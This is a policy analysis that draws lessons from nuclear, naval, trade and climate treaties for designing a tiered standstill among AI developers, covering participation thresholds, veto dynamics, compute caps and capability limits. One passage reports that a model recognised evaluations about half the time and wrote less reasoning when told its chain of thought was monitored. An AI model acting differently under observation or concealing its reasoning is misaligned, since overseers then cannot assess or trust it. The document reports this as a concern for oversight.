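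The United States and the Soviet Union wanted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to have no end date. Italy and West Germany were among the countries that resisted, because they did not want to give up the option of nuclear weapons permanently while others kept theirs. Under the compromise, a conference would meet 25 years after the treaty entered into force in 1970, and a majority of the parties would choose between extending it indefinitely and extending it for one or more fixed periods. The conference had no option under the treaty to end it immediately.

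The conference met in New York in April and May 1995. The nuclear-weapon states wanted an indefinite extension. Indonesia and some other countries without nuclear weapons preferred fixed periods, because each renewal would give them a chance to demand progress on disarmament. Opponents of the e-commerce moratorium had the same bargaining power at the WTO, but they could block renewal alone, whereas a minority in New York could not. More than 100 countries sponsored a Canadian proposal for an indefinite extension, so it clearly had a majority, and the conference adopted it without a vote.

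In return for the reluctant countries' consent, the conference also adopted stronger reviews every five years, a list of disarmament goals that included a complete test ban by 1996, and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. The extension took effect immediately, but these countries had to trust the nuclear-weapon states to keep their promises later. The Middle East still has no such zone, and the reviews of 2015 and 2022 both ended without an agreed final document. The countries without nuclear weapons had much less to bargain with because they could no longer withhold renewal.

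A wider group of AI developers would face the same choice if the core group asked it to make a standstill permanent. Its members would be wise to insist on first receiving what they were promised in return, or to make the permanent limit depend on receiving it.

Extending the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely did not keep every party in it. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb three years later. India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined.

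### New START runs out

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. It was stricter than the 1972 freeze because it counted warheads as well as launchers. Each country could deploy up to 1,550 warheads on 700 missiles and bombers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026).

The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020) gives the treaty's term as ten years from February 2011, with an extension of no more than five years. The United States and Russia extended it by the full five years in February 2021, two days before it would have lapsed. To keep the limits binding beyond that, they would have to negotiate a new agreement.

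The United States and Russia stopped checking each other's compliance with New START long before the treaty expired. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, Russia suspended its participation and stopped sharing the required data. Both countries said they still observed the limits, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026).

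In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin proposed that Russia and the United States keep to New START's limits informally for one more year. Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump called this a "good idea" but that his government never formally replied. On the day the treaty expired, Trump posted that experts should work on a new treaty instead, which Cyprus Mail's *Trump rejects Putin offer of one-year extension of New START deployment limits* (2026) treated as a refusal. In Abu Dhabi, American and Russian negotiators reportedly discussed an informal six-month arrangement. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, confirmed the discussions but said any extension would have to be formal.

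Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, then told parliament on 11 February that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. TASS's *Moratorium on exceeding New START remains as long as US complies* adds that Russia would judge American compliance from its daily analysis of US military policy. After 1977, each country had likewise kept to an expired limit on condition that the other did. But in 2026 the United States made no matching promise, and the two governments had no draft treaty to protect.

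Either country could also quickly exceed the old limits. Fox News cites expert estimates that each has roughly 4,000 warheads, with about 1,700 deployed. The deployed figure is above the treaty's limit of 1,550 mainly because the treaty counted each bomber as a single warhead. The other warheads are in storage, and existing missiles could carry some of them. Il Giornale's *Gli Usa rialzano lo scudo atomico* reports that all 400 American Minuteman III missiles now in silos carry one warhead each, although they were designed for more. The US Air Force said in February that it was ready to add warheads if ordered. According to Dir.bg, the government had not decided to do so, and it was unclear how long the work would take. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, warned senators that Russia could win a race to load extra warheads.

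Diplomacy has moved slowly since then. In late September 2026 Peskov said that talks on a replacement should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping of China met in Shenzhen on 19 November and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their joint statement contained no steps towards limits (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). Xi omitted China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts first, though that omission is a weak basis for further progress. Putin's original offer was for one year, which would end in February 2027.

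The United States cites China as its main reason for wanting a new agreement. Thomas DiNanno, the American official in charge of arms control, said after the expiry that a treaty with only one other nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026". The 2010 limits had been acceptable when China's arsenal was small. An AI agreement could become outdated in the same way, probably faster, if a company that was unimportant when the others signed caught up during the standstill.

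### Escalator clauses and the battleships of 1936

Some arms control treaties include an escalator clause, which frees the parties from a limit if a country outside the treaty exceeds it. The best-known example is in the Second London Naval Treaty, which Britain, France and the United States signed in March 1936, two months after Japan walked out of the negotiations.

The treaty limited new battleships to 35,000 tons and their guns to a calibre of 14 inches, and was due to last until the end of 1942. If Japan or Italy, which had both signed an earlier naval treaty, did not accept the gun limit by April 1937, it would rise automatically to 16 inches. If any country outside the treaty built ships that exceeded the treaty's limits, a party could exceed them too, but only as far as it thought its security required. It had to tell the other parties what it planned and why, and consult them on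 keeping the departure small.

Japan refused the gun limit, so the limit rose to 16 inches. Britain had already ordered 14-inch guns for its new battleships because it couldn't wait, but the United States was able to switch to the larger size. In early 1938 the three governments asked Japan to confirm that it was not building oversized battleships. Japan declined to answer, and in June the three governments raised the tonnage limit to 45,000. They had still underestimated the *Yamato*, which Japan was building in secret. It came to more than 60,000 tons and had 18-inch guns.

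The Soviet Union tried to add something similar to the Interim Agreement in 1972. Its negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, announced that the Soviet Union could build more submarines if America's NATO allies expanded their own fleets beyond a stated level. Smith rejected this claim, and Semenov repeated it on the day of the signing. The two governments therefore signed the same text while disagreeing about when the Soviet Union could exceed its submarine limit.

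An escalator clause makes it safer to sign an AI agreement, because a developer knows it won't be held to a limit while a hold-out overtakes it. It also lets parties raise one limit without abandoning the rest. But a single hold-out can then cause the limit to be raised for everyone, and a developer that planned around the original limit may do worse than one that waited, as happened to Britain with its guns. The parties would also have to decide what counts as proof that a hold-out has exceeded the limit. The naval powers acted on suspicion and a refusal to answer, and they misjudged the size of the ships by a wide margin. Rumours about a rival's secret training run could easily be as unreliable.

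### Turning a standstill into a lasting limit

Whether a time-limited commitment lasts depends heavily on the text of the original agreement. The NPT specified who would decide its future, when, by what majority and between which options, and every option extended the treaty. New START allowed only one extension. The test moratorium had no procedure for deciding whether to continue it. AI developers that hope to make a standstill permanent should therefore set out the decision procedure in their first agreement, before anyone knows who will be ahead when the decision is made.

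A reluctant developer might see agreeing to a majority vote on permanence as accepting a permanent limit, and refuse to sign. A milder version would let the majority extend the standstill but allow each developer to leave when the original term ended.

The test ban suggests that a permanent limit is likely to cover less than the temporary halt before it. Governments can promise to stop nearly anything for a year or two while they negotiate, but they hesitate to give something up permanently unless they can verify that their rivals have done the same. AI developers, for instance, might be able to make a limit on the largest training runs permanent, but not a limit on research.

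There is also a case for continuing to observe the limits informally if the parties miss the deadline. Two rival governments did so for almost nine years after 1977, so a missed deadline need not start a race immediately. But the 2026 arrangement rests on one government's conditional promise and the other's silence, and it would be unwise to design an AI standstill that relies on its members doing better.

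### Counting missiles and training models

The United States and the Soviet Union were the dominant parties to the main nuclear agreements. In 1972 they owned nearly all the world's nuclear weapons, so a deal between them covered almost the whole problem. AI developers are more numerous, and they depend on investors and answer to governments that may want them to go faster. A company may also merge with another or lose its best researchers to a developer that hasn't signed the agreement.

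A missile silo takes a long time to build and doesn't move, so satellites can find it. Satellites can also find a large data centre, but they can't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or serving customers. That makes a training run more like the extra warheads inside a missile, which the 1972 negotiators didn't count, than like a silo.

Nuclear powers could tolerate some cheating. A country with more than a thousand launchers could still destroy its rival if the rival secretly built 50 more, so neither needed perfect information about the other. AI developers may not have this margin, because a more capable model could help its owner build the next one. If so, an AI agreement would need better verification than the missile agreements had, even though AI development is harder to observe.

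## How many must join before the commitment binds

The missile agreements of 1972 needed only two governments, but an agreement among six or eight AI developers has to specify how many must accept it before it binds anyone. A low threshold can bind some developers while their strongest rivals remain unrestricted. A high threshold protects those who sign from this, but it creates pivotal parties, without which the others cannot reach the threshold. A pivotal party can block the whole agreement by staying out, or demand concessions for joining.

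Existing treaties use four main formulas to determine when they take effect: a minimum number of parties, a minimum combined share of whatever the treaty covers, both together, or a list of named parties that must join.

### About 90% of the trade

In the Information Technology Agreement of December 1996, governments promised to abolish customs duties on computers, chips, telephone equipment and similar goods by 2000. The lower duties applied to goods from every WTO member, so a country could stay out, keep its own duties and still export duty-free to those that had joined. A high participation threshold limits this free riding because it leaves few outsiders.

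The WTO's *Ministerial Declaration on Trade in Information Technology Products* (1996) made the tariff cuts conditional on acceptances by 1 April 1997 from participants with "approximately 90 per cent" of world trade in the products. Raghavan's *ITP Pact Nets Less Than 90% 'Threshold'* (1997) reports that the figure was mainly the European Community's demand. The 29 original participants had about 83% of the trade. Participation was still below 90% at the start of February, when Malaysia, with nearly 5.5%, had not yet joined. By 26 March, Malaysia and ten others had joined, and the 40 participants had 92.5%, according to the WTO's *Elimination of tariffs on computer products by year 2000 agreed* (1997).

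Without Malaysia the total would have been about 87%. That might have been enough, because the declaration let participants consider other factors if they fell "somewhat short" of 90% and decide for themselves whether they had met the condition. This vagueness weakened Malaysia's bargaining position, since the others could plausibly have gone ahead without it. AI developers would probably want a firmer number, because the developer missing from an 87% agreement could be the one the others fear most.

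The agreement later grew to 82 participants and about 97% of the trade, according to the WTO's *Information Technology Agreement*.

### How Russia came to decide the fate of Kyoto

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits on greenhouse gas emissions for industrialised countries. It had a double threshold for entering into force, as did the earlier Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. According to the United Nations treaty record, the Kyoto Protocol would enter into force 90 days after at least 55 parties had ratified it, including industrialised countries that together produced at least 55% of all industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990.

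The United States had 36% of those emissions and Russia 17%, according to the Sun Journal. At first neither could block the protocol alone, because the other industrialised countries had 64% without the United States and 83% without Russia. President George W. Bush withdrew American support in 2001, which left the remaining countries with 64% if Russia joined and only 47% if it did not. UN News' *Russia hands Annan ratification of Kyoto climate pact* called Russian ratification "vital". The American refusal alone had given Russia a veto, since Russia's share of emissions had not changed. Japan, with about 8.5%, also gained a veto after Australia refused, but it ratified in 2002.

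Russia did not ratify the Kyoto Protocol until November 2004. By then 124 countries had ratified it, more than twice the number required. Russia had used the time to bargain. In May 2004 the European Union agreed terms for Russia to join the WTO, and President Vladimir Putin said this would help the protocol's chances of ratification. The protocol entered into force on 16 February 2005, more than seven years after governments had adopted it.

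Anyone drafting a threshold for AI developers should work out who could prevent it from being met after each plausible refusal to join. The list of such parties can be badly out of date a year after the text opens for signature.

### A list of 44 states

A commitment that binds only once every party on a named list has joined allows no substitutes, whereas a share formula often lets one large party replace another. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996, which bans all nuclear explosions, lists 44 states that had nuclear weapons or the potential to build them. It enters into force 180 days after all 44 have ratified it (Peace and Health Blog, *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty CTBT*, 2026).

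Thirty years later, 35 of them have done so. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the other nine. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified but revoked its ratification in 2023, to put itself on the same footing as the United States, according to *Что такое ДВЗЯИ* in the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

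Tonga became the 179th state to ratify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in July 2026, according to *Tonga ratifies CTBT completing treaty universalisation* (2026) from CTBTO, the organisation preparing for the treaty. But 144 of the 179 are not on the list of states that must ratify before the treaty enters into force, so their ratifications bring it no closer. Some of the listed states still missing may be waiting for others to ratify first. An article from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research and advocacy group, predicted that China would ratify if the United States did.

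A treaty can be useful even before it meets its threshold for entry into force. Until the nuclear test ban treaty takes effect, the nuclear powers rely on national moratoria, which are separate promises not to test. These have held up surprisingly well. None of the five official nuclear powers has carried out a nuclear explosion since the mid-1990s, and North Korea carried out the last test anywhere in 2017. Of the more than 2,000 nuclear test explosions since 1945, fewer than 12 took place in the past three decades.

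The moratoria are now under strain. In autumn 2025, President Donald Trump told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that another department does the testing and that people disagreed about whether he meant explosions or missiles. Trump has repeated the idea several times since. According to Digi24's *Avertismentul Moscovei privind testele nucleare*, the Russian envoy Mikhail Ulyanov said Russia would have to take proportionate countermeasures if the United States or anyone else tested. Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, said in autumn 2026 that the global moratorium still existed, but that one test by a major power could start a "domino effect".

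The unmet threshold also holds up inspections. Floyd told Kommersant that the treaty's sensors can detect an explosion of 500 tonnes of TNT or more anywhere in the world, about a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb. Inspectors could investigate a suspected smaller test on site, but only after the treaty enters into force. About 250 experts recently rehearsed such an inspection in Namibia. The United States has accused China of testing in secret, which China denies, and nobody has the right to inspect. AI developers could avoid this problem by letting their inspectors start work before the limit takes effect.

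### Fifty states without nuclear weapons

A treaty is easiest to bring into force when it requires only a set number of members, whichever states they are. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons needed ratifications from any 50 states. It had them by October 2020 and took effect in January 2021, although no nuclear-armed state had joined. It had 69 parties by September 2023, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2023).

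None of these parties had to give up weapons of its own, so the absence of the nuclear powers put them at no new disadvantage. The Agreement on Electronic Commerce has the same kind of threshold, 45 acceptances, and its parties also give up little by promising not to charge duties on downloads. A headcount threshold would be much riskier for AI developers, because those bound by it would be competing with companies that had not joined.

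### Eight invented developers

Suppose that eight developers have the following shares of the world's frontier training compute. All the figures are invented.

| A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 20% | 18% | 12% | 10% | 8% | 6% | 4% |

The next table applies the formulas to them. The last column gives the largest share of compute that could remain outside a group that has reached its threshold.

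| Threshold | Developers that can block it alone | Most compute left outside |
|---|---|---|
| **At least 90% of compute** | A, B, C and D | 10% |
| **At least 75% of compute** | None | 24% |
| **Any six developers** | None | 42% |
| **Six developers with at least 75%** | None | 24% |
| **A named list of A, B, C and D** | A, B, C and D | 28% |

If the threshold is 90%, each of the four largest developers can veto the commitment by staying out, because each has a share of more than 10%. E has exactly 10%, so it has no veto. It would have one if the text required "more than 90%" instead of "at least 90%".

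No single developer can block the 75% threshold, so it looks much safer, but if A refuses to join, each of the other seven gains a veto. Those seven have 78% between them, and losing even H, with its 4%, would leave them at 74%. The American refusal gave Russia a veto in the same way. The smallest developer could then ask for nearly as much as the second largest in return for joining.

If six of the eight developers must join, C to H could meet the threshold while A and B stay outside with 42% of the compute. It is hard to see why C would accept that. A headcount also lets F, G and H block the commitment together, although they hold only 18% of the compute. Also requiring members to hold 75% of the compute, as Kyoto's negotiators might have done, prevents A and B from both staying out, but the three smallest developers could still block the commitment.

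### Adding the two tiers

A tiered commitment needs two thresholds. For example, the permanent restraint might bind once at least four developers with a combined 60% of compute have joined, and the standstill might bind once all participants, including the core group, hold 90%.

A, B, D and E accept the permanent restraint. Together they have 64%, so they meet the first threshold. C and F are willing to accept the standstill and would bring the total to exactly 90%.

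If F refuses, G and H can both join instead, which brings the total to 92%. C can't be replaced, because the other seven developers together have only 82%. A, B and D are equally necessary under the formula, but they have already accepted and given up most of their bargaining power. C can now ask for a shorter standstill or a higher limit, and the other developers must either agree or find another formula.

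They could lower the second threshold to 80%. The other seven would then be enough, so C would lose its veto. But the standstill could start without C, the third-largest developer, which has nearly a fifth of the compute. Any threshold either lets C block the standstill or allows one without C. A lower threshold does put pressure on C to join, if C would rather be inside than have the others agree without it.

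The core group also has a pivotal pair, A and B. Either can stay out, but not both, because the other six have only 58% between them.

### Which tier takes effect first?

The parties could start with the standstill and add the permanent restraint later, start with the core group and add the others later, or have neither tier take effect until both thresholds are met. The table compares these sequences in two invented cases. In the first, C refuses to join. In the second, C and F join the standstill as planned, but E grows wary and accepts only the standstill, and nobody takes its place in the core group.

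| | C refuses | E accepts only the standstill |
|---|---|---|
| **Standstill first** | Nothing takes effect | A to F stand still (90%), with no permanent restraint yet |
| **Core group first** | A, B, D and E restrain themselves (64%), with no standstill | Nothing takes effect |
| **Both together** | Nothing takes effect | Nothing takes effect |

Starting both tiers' commitments together is the safest arrangement for the core group, because its members never restrain themselves without the others. It is also the easiest to block, because more parties must agree before either commitment starts. The United States and the Soviet Union brought the ABM Treaty and the Interim Agreement on strategic offensive arms into force together in 1972, but each had only the other to persuade.

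Starting with the core group avoids C's veto, but A, B, D and E must then hold back while developers with 36% of the compute carry on, and C may do better the longer it waits. The core group could protect itself with a right to leave if, for example, the standstill had not begun within a year. The Information Technology Agreement is better evidence for conditional promises than for going first. An early group with 83% of the trade attracted eleven more participants, but it did not cut any duties until July 1997, three months after the agreement had reached its threshold.

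In each column, starting with the standstill does at least as well as starting both tiers together. Both tiers set the same limit, so while the standstill lasts, the core group loses nothing if its permanent promise is not yet in force. The danger is that the promise never comes into force. If the core group is still one member short when the standstill expires, everyone is released from the limit on the same day. Something similar happened in digital trade, where the moratorium lapsed before the permanent agreement was ready.

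Starting with the standstill seems the best of the three options, provided the core group must sign well before it ends. The case is weaker if developers would use the standstill mainly to prepare for a race, as the Soviet Union prepared its 1961 nuclear tests during the test moratorium. A standstill with nothing after it might then be worse than no agreement.

### What signatories owe while they wait

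Years can pass between the first signature and the last. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the rules for treaties between states, covers this period in two articles.

Under Article 18, a state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A state that has ratified has the same duty until the treaty enters into force, provided that entry into force is not unduly delayed. Floyd relies on a generous reading of this rule when he argues that 188 states have already promised not to test, just by signing the CTBT.

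The duty is weaker than it sounds, because a signatory can end it by making clear that it does not intend to become a party. The United States did this in 2002 with the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. During Trump's first presidency, it also said it would not seek to ratify the CTBT, though lawyers could dispute whether that statement was clear enough to end its duty. For states that have ratified the CTBT, the duty lapses if the treaty's entry into force is unduly delayed, and 30 years might well count as undue delay.

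Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which obliges signatories not to defeat a treaty's purpose before it enters into force, would be hard to apply in some AI cases. If governments signed a treaty to limit training runs, a signatory that allowed a run far above the limit before then would arguably defeat the treaty's purpose. A signatory that only stockpiled chips probably would not, although the chips might matter more later.

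Article 25 allows states to go further and apply a treaty, or part of it, provisionally before it enters into force. A state can normally stop by telling the others that it does not intend to become a party. Governments applied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade provisionally for 47 years, from 1948 until the WTO replaced it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's article suggests that American and Chinese ratification could lead to a similar arrangement for the CTBT, which would make its inspections available.

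Neither article covers companies, because the convention applies only to states. If AI developers signed the agreement themselves, they would have to write any interim duties into the text. For example, they could promise not to start any training run above the limit from the day they signed.

If developers must observe the commitment before enough have joined, those that sign early restrain themselves while others don't. Suppose developer E signs in January and developer C completes the threshold in November. E has then held back for ten months while C trained whatever it liked, which is the situation the threshold was meant to prevent. The Soviet Union and the United States could safely observe their 1972 agreements early because they both began on the day of signature. Developers that sign at different times would need lighter duties at first, such as declaring their compute and letting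 inspectors set up their equipment. Full restraint could begin on a shared date near the end of this interim period, and every interim duty should lapse if the threshold is still unmet after, say, a year.

### Who counts the compute?

A share threshold needs somebody to calculate the shares. For the Information Technology Agreement, the WTO's staff did this using the latest trade data, and the participants then decided together whether they had reached roughly 90%. The Council of the European Union (1997) had already recorded on 24 March, two days before that decision, that the threshold had been met.

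Governments already collect trade statistics, but AI developers mostly treat the details of their training runs as commercial secrets, so an AI agreement would need an auditor with access to their records. Members could grant that access as a condition of joining, but hold-outs would have no reason to. The auditor would have to estimate the hold-outs' compute from outside, perhaps from chip sales and their data centres' electricity use.

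Small errors in compute estimates could decide whether the commitment binds. In the invented example, A to F have 90 of the 100 units of compute, and G and H have the other 10. If G and H really have 12, the total is 102 and the members' share is about 88%, so they miss the 90% threshold because of compute they don't own. An agreement could allow for this by accepting any estimate within a few percentage points of 90%, or by letting a majority of signatories decide close cases. Requiring unanimity for that decision would bring back the veto.

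The date of the figures matters too. Kyoto used 1990 emissions, as countries had reported them when they adopted the protocol, so no country could change its share afterwards. In AI, compute shares from seven years ago would be useless, and even last year's might be misleading. But using the latest data would give developers an incentive to build more data centres. E, with exactly 10%, would gain a veto over a 90% threshold by adding one small data centre if no one else expanded. The simplest solution is to fix the shares on a recent date just before negotiations begin, and let them expire if the agreement has not taken effect within a year or so.

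The auditor would also need to know what to count. A developer may rent its chips from another company, and may use the same chips to train models and to serve customers. Two honest auditors could calculate quite different shares unless the text specified how to count these chips.

### New developers and mergers

Suppose the standstill begins with members A to F holding 90 of the 100 units of compute. If a new developer then builds 15 units, the total rises to 115 and the members' share falls to 78%.

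In most treaties, the membership threshold applies only once, when the treaty enters into force. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty does not end merely because the number of parties later falls below that threshold, unless the text provides otherwise. The Kyoto Protocol stayed in force when Canada left in 2012. By then it also covered a much smaller share of global emissions, since China's emissions had grown greatly and the protocol set no limit on them.

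AI developers may not be willing to remain bound on those terms. They could make the 90% a continuing condition, so that the standstill ends whenever the members' share drops below it. But C would then keep its veto permanently, since it could end the standstill at any time by withdrawing, and a successful newcomer could end it without meaning to. A better rule would require a meeting when the share falls below a lower figure, such as 75%. The members could then raise the limit, try to recruit the newcomer, or end the standstill.

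Mergers can also make the threshold harder to meet. If E and F merged before it was reached, the new company would have 18% and a veto that neither had before. A threshold of six would then require six of seven developers to join, instead of six of eight.

Companies could also affect a headcount by dividing themselves up. Counts of governments vary for a similar reason. Raghavan counted 14 original signatories to the Information Technology Agreement because he treated the European Union as one, while the WTO counted the EU's members separately and got 29. An AI agreement should therefore count a parent company and all its subsidiaries once, so that A can't help meet a headcount by signing three times.

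The most awkward merger would be between companies in different tiers. If C, which accepted only the standstill, bought D, which accepted the permanent restraint, the agreement would need a rule for which commitment bound the merged company. If the permanent limit covered only D's old data centres, C could move D's researchers to its own and continue development there after the standstill. If it covered the whole company, no developer in the wider group would want to buy one in the core group. Covering the whole company is probably the better rule, but D's investors might see the loss of possible buyers as another disadvantage of joining.

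## What AI developers would restrain and how it would be measured

Once enough developers have joined, each needs to know exactly what it has promised not to do. The hypothetical examples so far have capped training compute, mostly because compute is easy to quantify. Developers could instead limit their models' capabilities, how soon a new model may help build the next one, or what they release to customers.

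The restraint that developers choose has to stay meaningful for as long as they promise to keep it. This is fairly easy for a two-year standstill but very hard for a limit with no end date, so a restraint that works well for the wider group may work poorly for the core group.

### A ceiling on training compute

Engineers can estimate a training run's compute before it starts. For the usual kind of language model, the rule of thumb is six floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight for each token (a word or part of a word). A hypothetical model with a trillion weights that learns from 20 trillion tokens would need 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. A developer that has promised to stay below 10^26 FLOP would therefore know, before spending any money on this model, that training it would break the promise.

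Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose the strictest compute limit in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that regards superintelligence as an extinction risk. Their draft treaty, led by the United States and China, would prohibit new training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. They set the cap low because nobody knows how much compute it takes to produce a dangerous model.

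A cap of 10^24 FLOP is below what developers had used to train models by 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Under the treaty, people could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another with that much compute.

The larger figures in public debate are thresholds that determine which models or companies a law covers, not caps. A developer may exceed them if it meets the law's requirements. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) includes the claim that a draft bill circulated by Anthropic set this threshold at 10^25, while current frontier models take about 10^27. Hot Air is an opinion site openly hostile to Amodei, and developers seldom publish their compute, so 10^27 is only a rough guide.

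| Training compute | What happens above it | Share of a 10^27 FLOP run |
|---|---|---|
| **10^22 FLOP** | The draft treaty requires approval and monitoring | 0.001% |
| **10^24 FLOP** | The draft treaty prohibits the run | 0.1% |
| **10^25 FLOP** | The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties | 1% |
| **10^26 FLOP** | Laws in California and New York can apply | 10% |

### How a fixed cap loosens

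Developers keep finding ways to get a better model from the same amount of compute. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after t years a compute cap of C allows models as capable as C × g^t would have allowed at the start. The next table applies this to a cap of 10^25 FLOP.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | After one year | After two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Three times** | 3 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^27 |
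| **Six times** | 6 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^26 | 7.8 × 10^28 |

Both rates are assumptions. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. At that rate, efficiency grows a little under threefold each year, with a range from under twofold to just over fivefold. The rate could now be higher because AI has begun to help with the research, or lower under a strict cap if some improvements only work in very large training runs.

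Even the slower rate would undermine a permanent limit. Under the treaty's cap of 10^24, developers would match today's 10^27 runs in a little over six years if efficiency tripled every year, and in a little under four if it rose sixfold. Scher and colleagues expect this, so they would also restrict research into better algorithms. That is a much heavier demand than cancelling a training run, because developers would have to forbid employees to work on good ideas, and it is much harder to know whether they have stopped.

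A cap could instead fall each year to cancel out gains in efficiency. If negotiators expected efficiency to triple each year, they would lower a cap of 10^25 to about 1.1 × 10^24 after two years. But if efficiency actually rose sixfold each year, the lowered cap would still allow four times as much effective compute as the original did, and developers would have accepted the cuts without holding capability constant. Negotiators would need to review the rate regularly, and each review would give reluctant developers another chance to ask for concessions.

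Developers could also evade a cap on training compute by splitting one large run into several, or by training a smaller model on a larger model's answers, which gives it some of the larger model's ability with little training compute of its own. They could also use more compute after training, which falls outside the cap, by letting the model reason at length before it answers.

These defects are tolerable in a standstill of a year or two. Better algorithms might make the permitted compute ten or thirty times as effective, which is a large gain, though unrestrained developers would benefit from the same algorithms and from larger training runs. But a fixed compute cap with no end date would soon restrain very little.

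### Limits on what a model can do

A limit on capability doesn't erode in this way, because it applies to the finished model regardless of how the developer made it. Amodei prefers capability limits to compute caps, and would let a government agency set the thresholds at which his proposed law blocks a model. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that companies would also have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally.

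The effect of a power to block models depends heavily on how severe a risk must be before the agency can act. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary on Amodei's essay, a draft bill that Anthropic had earlier shown to congressional staff let the government seek to halt a model only over an imminent risk. The risk had to involve more than $1 billion in expected damage or more than 50 people killed or badly hurt. The essay would allow intervention well before that point. Both texts let the government block models, but developers could do far more under the draft before the government could intervene.

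A model's capabilities are also hard to measure. A developer can test a model only once it exists, so a capability limit may take effect after a dangerous model has already been built. Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails might still succeed on another attempt or with different instructions.

The model may also behave differently because it has recognised the test. Rodriguez reports in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, could tell it was being tested about half the time. When testers told Astra that someone was reading its chain of thought, the written record of its reasoning, it wrote down much less. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A binding capability limit would need a rule for such uncertain results. Counting them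 as passes would make the limit weak, but counting them as failures could stop nearly every new model.

A developer close to the threshold also has little reason to look hard for the ability that would require it to stop. thezvi has a similar worry about Amodei's mandatory risk reports. He doubts anyone could specify them tightly enough to prevent a determined company from gaming them. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, go further, arguing that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably predict a model's dangers, so judging models one by one will fail and give companies "a stamp of approval", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

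Their objection is strongest against a threshold close to what models can already do, where a small error in testing decides the result. A limit on something far beyond current models leaves more room for error, at least for now. It is also easier to make permanent, because no developer has to give up a product it already sells.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and temporarily pause advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive rules. Like the 1972 missile agreements, the bill applies both the permanent and the temporary limit to the same parties. The ban would still need a test for when a model has surpassed people, and an AI system may be far better than people at mathematics long before it can run a shop.

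### OpenAI's proposal to measure perplexity

OpenAI also favoured capability thresholds in its statement of 30 November 2026. The company wants to limit how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people, even if developers make it safe, because people may be unable to control something they can't understand. The limits would rise as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. OpenAI says passing the first threshold should depend mainly on how well people can follow what a model is doing (monitorability), because it has found that more capable models are harder to monitor.

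The statement contains no number. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it a "high-level idea" in a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*. But the company names a measure, perplexity, which it describes as its closest approximation to a model's IQ.

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text, and it gives each possible token a probability. To calculate log-perplexity, engineers take the logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, average these logarithms and remove the minus sign. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score 0. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives scores for several models. The last column below converts them to probabilities, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

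| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-3.5, behind the first ChatGPT** | 0.99 | 37% |
| **GPT-4** | 0.91 | 40% |
| **The model that began solving open problems in mathematics** | 0.76 | 47% |
| **The range where Pachocki expects further "transformative" abilities** | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% |

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on a score they won't go below until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a replacement for reading a model's chain of thought. They would then set the next limit. Altman backed the proposal, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). Pachocki did not suggest a first limit or a date for one.

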